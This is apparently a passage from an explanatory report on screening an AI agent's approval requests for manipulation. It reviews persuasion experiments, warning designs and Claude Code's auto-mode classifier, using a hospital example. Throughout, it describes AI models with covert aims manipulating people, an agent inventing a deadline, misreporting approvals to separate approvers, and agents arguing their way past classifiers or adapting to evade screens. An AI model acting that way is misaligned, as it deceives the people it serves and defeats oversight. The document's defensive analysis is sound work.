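The researchers then had GPT-4o apply prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or unethical persuasion to every conversation, and compared the nine resulting scores with the size of the belief shift. Eight of the nine correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.04, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. These included the correlation for the prompt from MentalManip, the collection of film dialogues, which was −0.022. The ninth correlation was 0.137, but it was for a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, not for a tactic detector. The same framework's score for whether the chatbot used any unethical strategy had a correlation of −0.023.

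Next, Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict the shift directly. Each model received the conversation, the statement and the person's starting rating, and predicted the final rating. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. Adding the person's demographics and personality scores didn't consistently help. According to the abstract, models underestimate how far people move, but the detailed results are mixed. GPT-4o's average predicted shift was too small, while those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 were too large.

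### What correlations of 0.14 and 0.46 allow

Suppose a hospital ranks 1,000 requests by a screen's score and flags the top 100. It hopes to catch the 100 requests that would move the manager most. If scores and influence both follow roughly bell-shaped curves, the screen would do about this well:

| Correlation between score and influence | Of the 100 most influential requests, number flagged | Pairs of requests ranked in the right order |
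|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 10 | 50% |
| 0.137 | 15 | 55% |
| 0.46 | 30 | 65% |

A correlation of 0.46 is therefore useful for deciding which requests to read first, but a poor basis for blocking them, since the screen would still miss 70 of the 100. It is also little help in predicting how much any single person will shift. GPT-4o's predictions had a typical error of about 20 points, hardly better than the 22 points from predicting the average shift for everybody.

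Even 0.46 probably overstates how well a screen for approval requests would do. The models read whole conversations, including the person's own replies, and a reply like "that makes sense, I'll try it" strongly suggests that the person was persuaded. A screen that reads a request before the manager does would have no such reply to read, and it usually wouldn't know the manager's starting opinion. On the other hand, people's ratings of their own beliefs are noisy, which limits how well any method can do, and current models are much more capable than the ones in this test.

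The gap between 0.137 and 0.46 also overstates the advantage of direct prediction. Shen and colleagues compared the detectors with the size of the shift in either direction, while the predictions had to get the direction right and could use the starting rating. The general persuasiveness rating scored only 0.095 against the signed shift.

Predictions were best when the chatbot had a harmful aim and a profile of the person, with GPT-4o reaching 0.54. They were worst, at 0.18 to 0.34, when the chatbot had a profile and a well-meant aim. Shen and colleagues suggest that more overt persuasion is easier to predict. If so, a screen that estimates influence would be weakest against subtle requests, as tactic detectors seem to be.

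Shen and colleagues consider it worthwhile in its own right to find deceptive language, manipulation tactics or unethical strategies, and they describe predicting belief change as a fundamentally different task. That seems fair, because a manipulative tactic is a real problem even when it doesn't change the decision. But a hospital shouldn't read a high tactic score as a sign that the manager is about to decide badly, or a low one as a sign that the decision is safe.

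### More manipulative cues, similar results

PUPPET can't settle whether the tactics themselves matter, because a detector that is bad at finding tactics would also show no link with belief shift. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to an answer by varying how manipulative the AI was. In nine experiments, 10,101 people in the US, UK and India considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. About a third read cards with one-sided arguments. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal of steering them to a particular answer. The researchers instructed one version to use specific manipulative cues and the other not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

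The researchers tracked eight cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, and false urgency or scarcity. They had a language model look for these cues in the policy conversations, the only ones for which they had checked its judgements. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't.

In the policy conversations, there was no detectable difference between the effects of the more manipulative version and the other version. If the cues were the main reason people changed their minds, the more manipulative version should have changed more minds. Both versions did better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing beliefs and getting people to take a step such as signing a petition. Neither did detectably better than the cards at getting people to donate part of their bonus.

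The results for the other two subjects were less consistent. With investments, the more manipulative version did better at strengthening a view people already held, but not at reversing one or at getting them to stake money on it. With supplements, it did better at reversing a view. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative cues doesn't consistently predict how often it succeeds. But each version had only about 1,100 people per subject, so the study could have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

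In the policy conversations, people changed their beliefs less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's environment. No individual cue predicted what people did afterwards.

One explanation is that guilt trips backfire. Another is that the model resorted to guilt when somebody was already resisting, and that resistance caused both the guilt trip and the failure. The researchers didn't assign single cues at random, so the data can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a screen that is best at catching guilt trips may be best at catching some of the messages that approvers least need help with.

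The effects also varied a lot by topic and country. The model was most effective on investments and least on health, and people in India differed from those in the US or UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. A hospital therefore can't assume a tactic that failed on voters in one country will fail on its own finance staff.

### Hidden aims and neglected alternatives

A smaller trial suggests the same. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people made-up dilemmas about money or relationships, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants consulted either a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim, or one with both a hidden aim and a set of established psychological tactics.

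In the relationship dilemmas, people moved to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the assistant had only a hidden aim, 41.5% when it had the tactics as well, and 12.8% when it was neutral. In the money dilemmas, they did so in about 60% of cases with either manipulative assistant. The neutral assistant's rate there is given as 35.8% in the abstract and 28.3% in the results section, but both are much lower.

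The added tactics may mainly have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. In the money dilemmas, 28.9% of people who faced the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% of those who faced only the hidden aim. But Sabour and colleagues found somewhat larger changes in people's ratings of the financial options when the assistant had the tactics, so the tactics may have had some effect. An assistant given only a hidden aim can also use tactics without being told to, as Gemini did in 8.8% of its replies. The trial therefore shows that an assistant can manipulate people without being given a list of tactics, but it doesn't show that manipulation can succeed without any tactics.

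The book-shopping experiment provides the best evidence on the other side. Salvi and colleagues found that measurable features of the text accounted for over 90% of the drop in promoted choices when the chatbot hid its persuasion. So influence can show up in the text in ways a program could detect, at least in shopping advice.

Most lists of tactics would miss these traces, though. The strongest predictor was hedging about the books the chatbot wasn't promoting, for example with caveats and warnings. The next strongest was describing those books in flat, unappealing terms. Superlatives about the promoted books predicted nothing, perhaps because nearly every conversation contained them. The chatbot chose its strategies in response to each shopper, so these associations may not be causal.

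A screen could look for the same imbalance in an approval request. If the hospital agent spends six sentences on buying pumps and one on renting them, and that one contains two warnings, a count would reveal it. A person would still have to interpret the count, because renting may be a bad idea. The count would also miss the most extreme form of neglect, a request that never mentions renting.

### Many facts, fewer of them true

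The largest experiments on AI persuasion suggest that the most effective approach is to present facts and evidence, which isn't manipulation in the usual sense. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 people in the UK about 707 political issues. They randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the person's moral values, and facts and evidence. Telling a model to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the plain instruction.

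The researchers then counted the factual claims in each conversation. Strategies that led to more claims were generally more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more movement in opinion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that AI companies had trained for public use. Tailoring the argument to the person, a common worry about AI persuasion, added less than half a point on average.

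Models were also less accurate when they made more claims. In one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5 showed similar drops. Presumably a model that has to produce 25 facts about a policy runs short of accurate ones. Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors may be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When they told a Llama model to fabricate information, it made slightly more false claims but didn't become more persuasive.

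A request written in this way could easily pass a tactic detector. The hospital agent could support its order with 25 claims about pump failures, prices and waiting times, without using guilt or flattery. At the accuracy measured for GPT-4o, nine or ten of those claims would be false. A claim checker might find them, but it would need 25 searches, and the remaining true claims could still be one-sided. If the claims are all true and fairly chosen, there is nothing to flag, and the manager ought to find them persuasive.

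People don't seem able to do this checking by intuition. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with laypeople, professional fundraisers and champion debaters. The number of claims again explained most of the variation in persuasiveness across 13 groups of conversations (89%), while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. The share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up.

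That 89% describes averages over hundreds of conversations, which makes it look much more impressive than anything in the PUPPET study. Averaging removes most of the differences between people that make a single reaction hard to predict. Counting claims could therefore help a hospital compare two agents over a year, but it would be much less useful for predicting whether a particular request will mislead the manager who reviews it.

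The same experiments suggest a precaution that needs no detector. The researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent after a delay of about 90 seconds, to match the debaters. This cut its effect from roughly 14 points to 10 and removed its advantage over debaters who had practised against it. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which one mattered. A hospital could similarly limit the length of requests, although this would also leave less room for evidence that the manager needs.

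A manager who writes back to test the agent's reasons may learn something important, but also gives the agent more chances to persuade. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

### Changing a belief and getting a signature

Approving a request is an action, and people don't always act on their beliefs. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask 14,779 people in the UK to support one of eight real petitions. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. In two experiments, talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

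The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the other. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. A strategy that could combine all the others added 23.7. With so few versions, the experiments could have missed a moderate correlation, but their results don't support using attitude change as a stand-in for approval.

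All eight strategies worked, including emotional appeals, warnings of later regret and helping people plan when and how to act. Their effects were fairly similar. If approvals resemble signatures, a screen may have trouble judging how dangerous a request is by identifying its tactic.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't yet support a petition, while most of the signatures it gained came from people who already did. Similarly, a finance manager who is already inclined to buy the pumps may need only a push to sign tonight, and a survey of the manager's beliefs before and after the message might show no change. However, signing a petition takes little effort and the signer isn't accountable for the result, so a manager with a budget to defend may react differently.

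### How to run a persuasion evaluation on approvers

A persuasion evaluation measures how much an AI system changes what people believe or choose. The studies above are all persuasion evaluations, but they tested members of the public on politics, shopping and personal advice. A hospital could run one on its own approvers and measure wrong approvals directly.

It would start by writing requests with a known right answer. Sabour and colleagues' dilemmas are a useful model because each had one best option, and the trial included a neutral assistant for comparison. For the hospital, the right answer should follow from its rules and records. For example, a request may ask for a permanent $100,000 limit when the rules allow only a one-off exception, or claim a deadline that the supplier's offer contradicts. About half of the requests should deserve approval, so that a manager can't get a perfect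 score by refusing everything.

The hospital would then write several versions of each bad request, one plain and the others with a single tactic added. It would assign the versions to managers at random, with no manager seeing the same case twice. The effect of a tactic is the share of wrong approvals for that version minus the share for the plain one. Running the screen on the same messages would show whether it flags the versions that do the damage. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

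| Version of the bad requests | Flagged by the screen | Wrongly approved by managers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3% | 10% |
| Guilt | 90% | 11% |
| Invented deadline | 12% | 24% |
| Selected figures | 8% | 19% |

A hospital with these results would have a screen that detects guilt trips very well but does little to prevent bad purchases. It would do better to spend money on checking deadlines than on improving the guilt detector. The reason to run the test is that the results for guilt and deadlines might easily be reversed with other managers.

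The hospital would need about 200 decisions on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrong approvals from 10% to 20%. It would need more if a few managers made most of the decisions. The four versions in the table would need about 800 decisions, not counting the good requests. Most hospitals would have to pool staff with other hospitals or recruit finance managers from elsewhere.

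Managers should also be free to check things as they normally would. Akbulut and colleagues stopped people from leaving the browser window during their experiment because its charities were fictitious, and Salvi and colleagues asked shoppers not to search the web. These rules made sense for those studies, but they ruled out outside checks, which are an approver's best defence. A hospital could record which managers phone the supplier, and count "ask for more information" as a possible answer alongside approval and refusal.

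Managers who know a test is under way will probably be more careful than usual. The hospital could get their general consent in advance, mix the test requests into the normal flow over several months, and make sure approving one doesn't spend any money. A short session with obvious test cases would be cheaper, but it would measure how managers decide when they expect a trick.

AI approvers need a separate test because they may have different weaknesses. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that false claims swayed AI reviewers more than open pressure did.

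### How AI companies test for manipulation

Google has published the most detailed tests in this area. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside cybersecurity, AI research, and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind (2026) explained in March that it bases its tests of models, including Gemini 3 Pro, on experiments like those by Akbulut and colleagues. It has also set what it calls an exploratory threshold for dangerous ability in manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to mention harmful manipulation or related ideas in their public documents.

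Google's threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm, so version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lists manipulation under misuse. The hospital's agent differs because nobody has told it to manipulate the manager. The version of Gemini with a covert goal but no instruction to manipulate is closer to the hospital's agent, although researchers gave it that goal.

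Outside researchers have tested whether models will attempt harmful persuasion. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for extreme positions, such as support for radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. These results measure willingness to persuade, not whether the persuasion works. They are also weak evidence about approval requests, because a model that refuses to promote terrorism may still be willing to urge a manager to buy pumps.

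### Whether a failed attempt is worth flagging

One reply to this evidence is that a screen should flag manipulation even if it never works. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, such as a bad decision, from process harm, which is the attempt to bypass someone's reasoning. On their account, manipulation always causes process harm, whether or not the person gives in. This harm always counts against the act, though other considerations can outweigh it. Offering an official a bribe is similarly wrong even if the official refuses.

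Keeping a record of failed attempts is also useful in practice, even if flagged tactics don't correlate with belief shift. A manager who resists a guilt trip today may be too tired to resist one next week, and a new colleague may be easier to pressure. The agent may also try another tactic when this one fails.

The reply makes a convincing case for flagging guilt trips, but it gives no reason to expect that flagging them will reduce wrong approvals. It is weaker if the approver is an AI system, since it isn't clear that an AI can be wronged, while a bad purchase costs the hospital just as much. It also doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as a misread deadline, which can lead the manager to the same wrong decision as a lie.

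## What to do with a flagged request

When a screen flags a request, the approver's organisation can pass it on with a warning, return it to the sender, rewrite it in neutral language, or show the approver only the proposed action and the evidence. Suppose the hospital's screen has flagged the agent's full request for a $100,000 limit, which includes an invented midnight deadline, a flattering order record and a guilt trip.

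| Response | What the finance manager receives |
|---|---|
| Warn | The whole message, with a note beside the deadline: "The supplier's offer lasts until the end of the month." |
| Return | Nothing until the agent sends a new version |
| Rewrite | The agent's claims in calm language, without the sentence about letting the nurses down |
| Withhold | A form showing the new limit, the price, the supplier's offer and the order history |

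Since most flags may be false alarms, the hospital also has to consider what each response does to an honest request.

### Warning the approver

The strongest result for warnings comes from an experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. In the experiment, 488 people in the US asked a chatbot for advice on everyday subjects, such as managing money. The chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as steering them towards risky investments. An ordinary chat window was shown to 250 people. After the chatbot's third reply, the other 238 saw a notice that it could be manipulative. They also saw a small tag under each reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the phrase that applied the pressure, named the tactic and explained what hidden aim it might serve.

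People without warnings moved an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the belief the chatbot was promoting. People with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less.

The tags were this reliable because they came from the chatbot's own plan rather than from a screening tool. Before writing each reply, the chatbot had to plan which tactic and which hidden aim, if any, it would use, and the interface displayed that plan. The 78% therefore shows roughly what warnings could achieve with near-perfect detection. The team's own attempt at a classifier was far less accurate than that.

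A real screen would miss some manipulation. If warnings helped only when they appeared, a screen with an 82% detection rate would reduce the belief shift by about 64%. The reduction could be smaller, because a manager who relies on the screen may believe an unflagged lie more readily than they would without it. The experiment also doesn't measure how much good advice people would reject because of false warnings, since every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot.

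The participants were members of the public seeking advice on subjects they felt unsure about. A finance manager already knows that the agent wants the money, so they may learn less from a warning. But the manager can do more with a warning, because they can phone the supplier. The participants rarely tried to verify anything. The warned group asked for sources or proof in only 1.1% of its 1,927 messages, some of which were sent before the notice appeared. The warnings also reduced people's trust in the chatbot's intentions more than their willingness to follow its advice. A flag should therefore probably suggest a specific check as well as name the tactic.

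It should also be short. People interviewed about an early version of the interface rarely used a side panel that listed every tactic so far, and they found the amount of information overwhelming. They preferred to see the manipulative phrase highlighted in the message.

#### Warnings that need no screen

A general warning may provide some of this protection without any detection. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans talked to an AI model that was trying to change their minds about a political issue. Some first read a short notice that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in their attitudes by about 46%. Telling people which way the AI would argue made no detectable further difference.

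The two studies used different models, subjects and measures, so the difference between 78 and 46 doesn't measure the effect of DISARM's tags. But a hospital could put a general notice on every request at almost no cost, so a screen's warnings need to work better than that notice, not just better than no warning.

A notice has to tell people something they don't already know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, which may be why the label didn't reduce the effect. When people also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal, the effect fell to 6.3 points. The finance manager already knows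 that the agent wants approval, so the notice should instead point out that the deadline isn't in the supplier's offer.

However, this chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, so the disclosure may have made good arguments less persuasive as well as bad ones. A general notice could similarly make the manager doubt a real deadline. A correct flag on a specific claim seems less likely to do that.

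#### Warning fatigue

All three experiments measured the effect of warnings in a single conversation, whereas a manager might see flags every day for years. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that their disclosure may become less effective as people get used to it. Some people interviewed for DISARM also thought repeated warnings could become a burden.

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic also paid for a study of 1,053 professional testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

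The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for automating these approvals. The testers were also responding to routine prompts, and a rare warning about manipulation might hold a manager's attention much better. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, perhaps because plans are less frequent and contain more to disagree with.

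A hospital should set the screen's threshold partly by how many flags the manager can investigate properly. If most of a year's flags are false, the manager may start dismissing them early and miss correct ones that arrive later. With a higher threshold, the screen would miss some manipulation, but the manager might catch more of it overall.

#### Warnings that backfire

Warnings can also make decisions worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied what happens when advisers disclose a conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral dissertation describes their experiment in full. Student advisers examined jars of coins and suggested a value to other students, who estimated each jar's value after seeing it only briefly and from a distance. The estimators earned more for accuracy, but some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high.

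The jars contained $18.16 on average. The conflicted advisers suggested an average of $20.16 when the estimators didn't know about the conflict of interest, and $24.16 when a note in bold type disclosed it. The estimators discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough, and their average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69. Cain and colleagues think that advisers felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned, and also exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Carnegie Mellon University reports that a later experiment with 97 pairs replicated the rise in advisers' suggestions.

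Both explanations apply only if the adviser knows about the warning. If the hospital flags a message without telling the agent, the agent has no reason to exaggerate. But the manager may still not discount the message enough.

In another experiment Cain describes, 112 students saw a figure that was 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how large the US population is. Some were warned that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. The figures strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. So if the hospital agent mentions the $400,000 cost of replacing every pump, a flag may not stop that number from influencing the manager, but removing the number probably would.

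A warning can increase the pressure to comply. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, paired strangers and had one advise the other on which of two prize draws to enter. Some advisers would get a prize draw of their own only if the other person chose the worse draw. Of the people with such an adviser, 42% chose the worse draw when they didn't know about the incentive, and 76% did when the adviser disclosed it. Those who were told trusted the advice less but felt awkward about denying the adviser a prize.

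This effect was weaker when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. The screen is already separate from the agent it flags. The hospital can add the other two safeguards by hiding the manager's decision from the agent at first and giving the manager an hour to reverse it. It isn't clear that people would feel a similar obligation to an AI agent, but an agent can make them feel obliged to someone else, as this one does by mentioning the nurses.

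Research on disclosure is mixed, and some experiments have found that it reduces bias. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that those experiments make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying. In real life, people usually learn only that an adviser might be biased and have to guess how much to discount the advice. DISARM's tags had a similar advantage over real-life disclosures because they were based on the chatbot's own plan. A hospital can get closer to those conditions by checking records, so that it can tell the manager "the supplier's offer contradicts this deadline" instead of "this message may contain emotional pressure," which leaves the manager guessing.

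### Returning the request to the sender

Claude Code has an auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, when an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in. A false alarm therefore usually means one retry, and the agent often finds another way to do the job.

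A hospital could return flagged requests in the same way, preferably asking for evidence. For example, it could require the agent to attach the supplier's offer. An honest agent can do this in seconds. An agent that invented the deadline has to correct it, drop it or forge a document, and the hospital can easily detect a forgery if it gets its own copy from the supplier. If the screen only objects to the guilt trip, the agent can delete the last two sentences and send the rest. The manager then gets a more professional message with the same false deadline, and has less reason to be suspicious.

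Detailed reasons help an honest agent fix its request, but they also show a dishonest one what to avoid. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent in most sessions now receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". The hospital could similarly reply "deadline needs a source" without revealing which words or records led to the flag.

Returning a request also takes time. If the discount really ended at midnight, a few rounds of corrections could cost the hospital $18,000. It might be sensible to return a request only once, then send it to the manager with the flag attached. The manager should also be able to see the earlier version, because an agent that withdraws a false deadline when challenged has still tried to use one.

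### Rewriting the request in neutral language

Rewriting spares the manager the emotional pressure without making them wait for the agent. A language model could do it in seconds if instructed to keep the facts and remove anything intended to hurry, flatter or shame the reader. The last row of this table comes from the separate request about faulty pumps.

| What the agent wrote | Neutral version | Result |
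|---|---|---|
| "If you refuse tonight, you will be the one who let them down." | Deleted | The pressure disappears and no information is lost. |
| "The supplier's discount ends at midnight." | "The discount expires at midnight." | The false claim remains. |
| "I placed 40 orders this year, and 38 came in on budget." | "95% of this year's orders met their budgets." | The figure is still misleading. |
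| "A patient could die tonight." | "The pumps have a reported fault." | The manager loses a good reason to hurry. |

Rewriting the request may make the invented deadline more convincing, because the calm language seems to come from the hospital. The rewritten version should make clear whose claim it is: "The agent states that the discount ends at midnight. Nobody has checked this." If a claim checker has already found the supplier's offer, the rewriter can give the correct date instead.

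In the case of the faulty pumps, the rewriter should take the opposite precaution and keep any claim that would change the decision if it were true, however alarming it sounds. "The agent states that the fault could kill a patient tonight" is neutral enough and still conveys the urgency to the manager. But the rewriter may misjudge which claims matter to the decision. It also reads the agent's original message, so persuasive wording could influence its summary.

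Neutral wording probably does little against an agent that persuades mainly with facts, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot did. A rewriter can leave out irrelevant numbers, such as the $400,000 for replacing every pump, and doing so may work better than a warning. But a faithful rewriter will pass on relevant claims that are false unless someone has checked them.

### Withholding the sender's prose

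Claude Code's auto mode goes further and hides the agent's explanations from the model that approves its actions. According to Anthropic, low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, go ahead without review. For most other actions, a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its tools. It first makes a quick decision to allow or block the action, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it decides to block, it reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step.

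Anthropic leaves out the agent's prose mainly because the agent could argue its way past the classifier, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The company wants the classifier to "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said." In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier miss more actions that went beyond the user's instructions. Leaving out the user's messages along with the agent's messages and the tool output reduced the misses further, but the classifier then blocked things that users had plainly asked for. An approver seems to need the original instructions more than the agent's account of them.

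Anthropic has published several error rates for the classifier, all of them for dangerous commands, not manipulative requests.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Claude Code for Anthropic staff | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| 1,053 dangerous commands from the study of testers | 11% missed |
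| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | 12% missed, falling to 7% after improvements |

The first three results are from the original version and the other two are from August 2026. The 17% comes from so few cases that the true rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

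*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an outside test of the original version, was much less favourable. It used deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the limits on the agent weren't. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the result as an 81% miss rate across 128 scenarios. Many of the risky actions were file edits that never reached the classifier, so withholding the agent's prose could not have helped catch them. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

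The improvement from 12% to 7% came mainly from giving the classifier more context about the system it protects, such as whether a code repository is public. This suggests that good records can partly replace the agent's explanations.

In auto mode, the classifier sees some prose. According to Anthropic's documentation, it reads the tasks and messages that the agent sends to other agents, and the final reports that its subordinate agents return. This description covers the checks that Claude Code itself sends. Anthropic's servers now do the checking in many sessions, so it may not apply to every session.

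#### What a form would show the manager

For the spending limit, the hospital could replace the agent's message with a form:

> The agent requests a permanent increase in its spending limit from $10,000 to $100,000 so that it can buy 20 infusion pumps for $90,000. The supplier is offering that price until the end of the month, after which the pumps will cost $108,000, and it charges 15% for returns. The agent has placed two orders above $5,000 this year, and both were 50% over budget. Hospital rules also allow approval of this order only, without raising the limit.

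The form leaves out the guilt trip and gives the true deadline instead of the false one. It also lists the large orders separately and shows that the higher limit would be permanent, which the agent's message never mentioned. Of the four responses, only this one deals with the pressure, the false claim, the misleading figure and the missing alternative. But most of the benefit depends on the form being well designed and connected to the right records. If the agent filled in every field itself, it could still mislead the manager without using persuasive language.

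The form can't include information that nobody has recorded. If a nurse phoned the agent an hour ago about a pump that stopped without an alarm, the maintenance log may not mention it yet. The hospital could add a field for urgent reasons, with a link to a record or the name of someone to call. An agent could misuse this field too, but a short claim such as "Nurse Okafor on Ward 4 reported the fault at 18:10" is easier to check than a whole message.

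Withholding also hides where the agent got its information. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that tries to cancel "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. The classifier can't distinguish a name the agent looked up from one it made up, and Anthropic accepts this limitation to keep hostile text away from the classifier. The hospital would have the same problem with a supplier's account number, unless the form linked the number to the contract it came from.

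The hospital can still screen and store the agent's full message while showing the manager only the form, then let the manager open the message after making a provisional decision. This gives an honest agent a chance to explain something the form left out. If the manager changes their mind after reading the message, the hospital will know that the prose made the difference and can look more closely at the message's claims.

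### When a request needs several approvers

For a $90,000 purchase, the hospital might require consent from both the head nurse and the finance manager. The agent could write to the manager, "The head nurse has approved these pumps", and to the head nurse, "Finance has approved the money and is only waiting for you." If neither has agreed, both messages are false, but each recipient might find theirs plausible.

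Comparing the two messages would reveal the problem. A program can extract the claims from each and match those about the same subject, such as the price, the deadline, the alternatives or who has already agreed. It should flag contradictions, and also important facts that only one approver received. Some differences are harmless, because the head nurse needs to know about the alarms and the manager about the return charge. But if the agent tells the manager that the old pumps will last another month and tells the head nurse that they could fail tonight, both approvers should know about the contradiction.

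The comparison can't detect a lie that the agent tells everyone. If both messages give the same false deadline, they agree, so someone still has to check the deadline against the supplier's offer.

It would be simpler for the hospital to make the agent send one request that both approvers can read, and to show approvals only from its own records. A false notice of approval, like the one in the AISI test, would then have no effect. The hospital could also hide each approver's decision until both have decided, so that neither signs merely because the other did.

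#### Screens that miss the same requests

Two approvers provide less protection than they seem to if both rely on the same screen. Suppose the screen misses 30% of manipulative requests. If both approvers use it on the same request, neither gets a warning 30% of the time. If each has a separate screen that also misses 30%, the result depends on how often the two screens miss the same requests:

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

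Here p is the miss rate of each screen and ρ is the correlation between their errors. When ρ is 0, a miss by one screen doesn't change the chance that the other misses the same request, and when ρ is 1, they always miss the same requests.

| Screens | Calculation | Neither approver gets a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One shared screen | 0.30 | 30% |
| Two independent screens | 0.30 × 0.30 | 9% |
| Two screens with errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70 | 19.5% |

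With a correlation of 0.5, the second screen removes only about half of the misses that an independent one would. It also adds false alarms. If each screen flags 5% of honest requests, at least one will flag 7.4% at that correlation, or nearly 10% if the screens are independent.

A second screen from a different company may not be independent of the first. Suppose a fifth of manipulative requests contain nothing suspicious in the text, like the calmly stated false deadline. Two screens that read only the text will both miss all of these. If each also misses one in eight of the remaining requests, independently of the other, each misses 30% overall and both miss about 21%. A monitor model paired with a claim checker would probably do better than two monitor models, because the claim checker can find the supplier's offer.

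The second check also has to be good at catching dangerous requests. Anthropic's study of testers offers a rough comparison, since the testers and the auto mode classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The classifier missed 116, and the testers caught only six of those. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16, and both would still have approved the other 100. A tired second approver who clicks through most requests therefore adds very little, even with their own screening tool, unless they stop and check when it flags something.

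## How a sender adapts when it knows it is screened

Most published detection rates were measured on messages from senders that had no reason to avoid a screen. A hospital's agent may have a reason, and how it adapts will depend on how much it learns about the screen.

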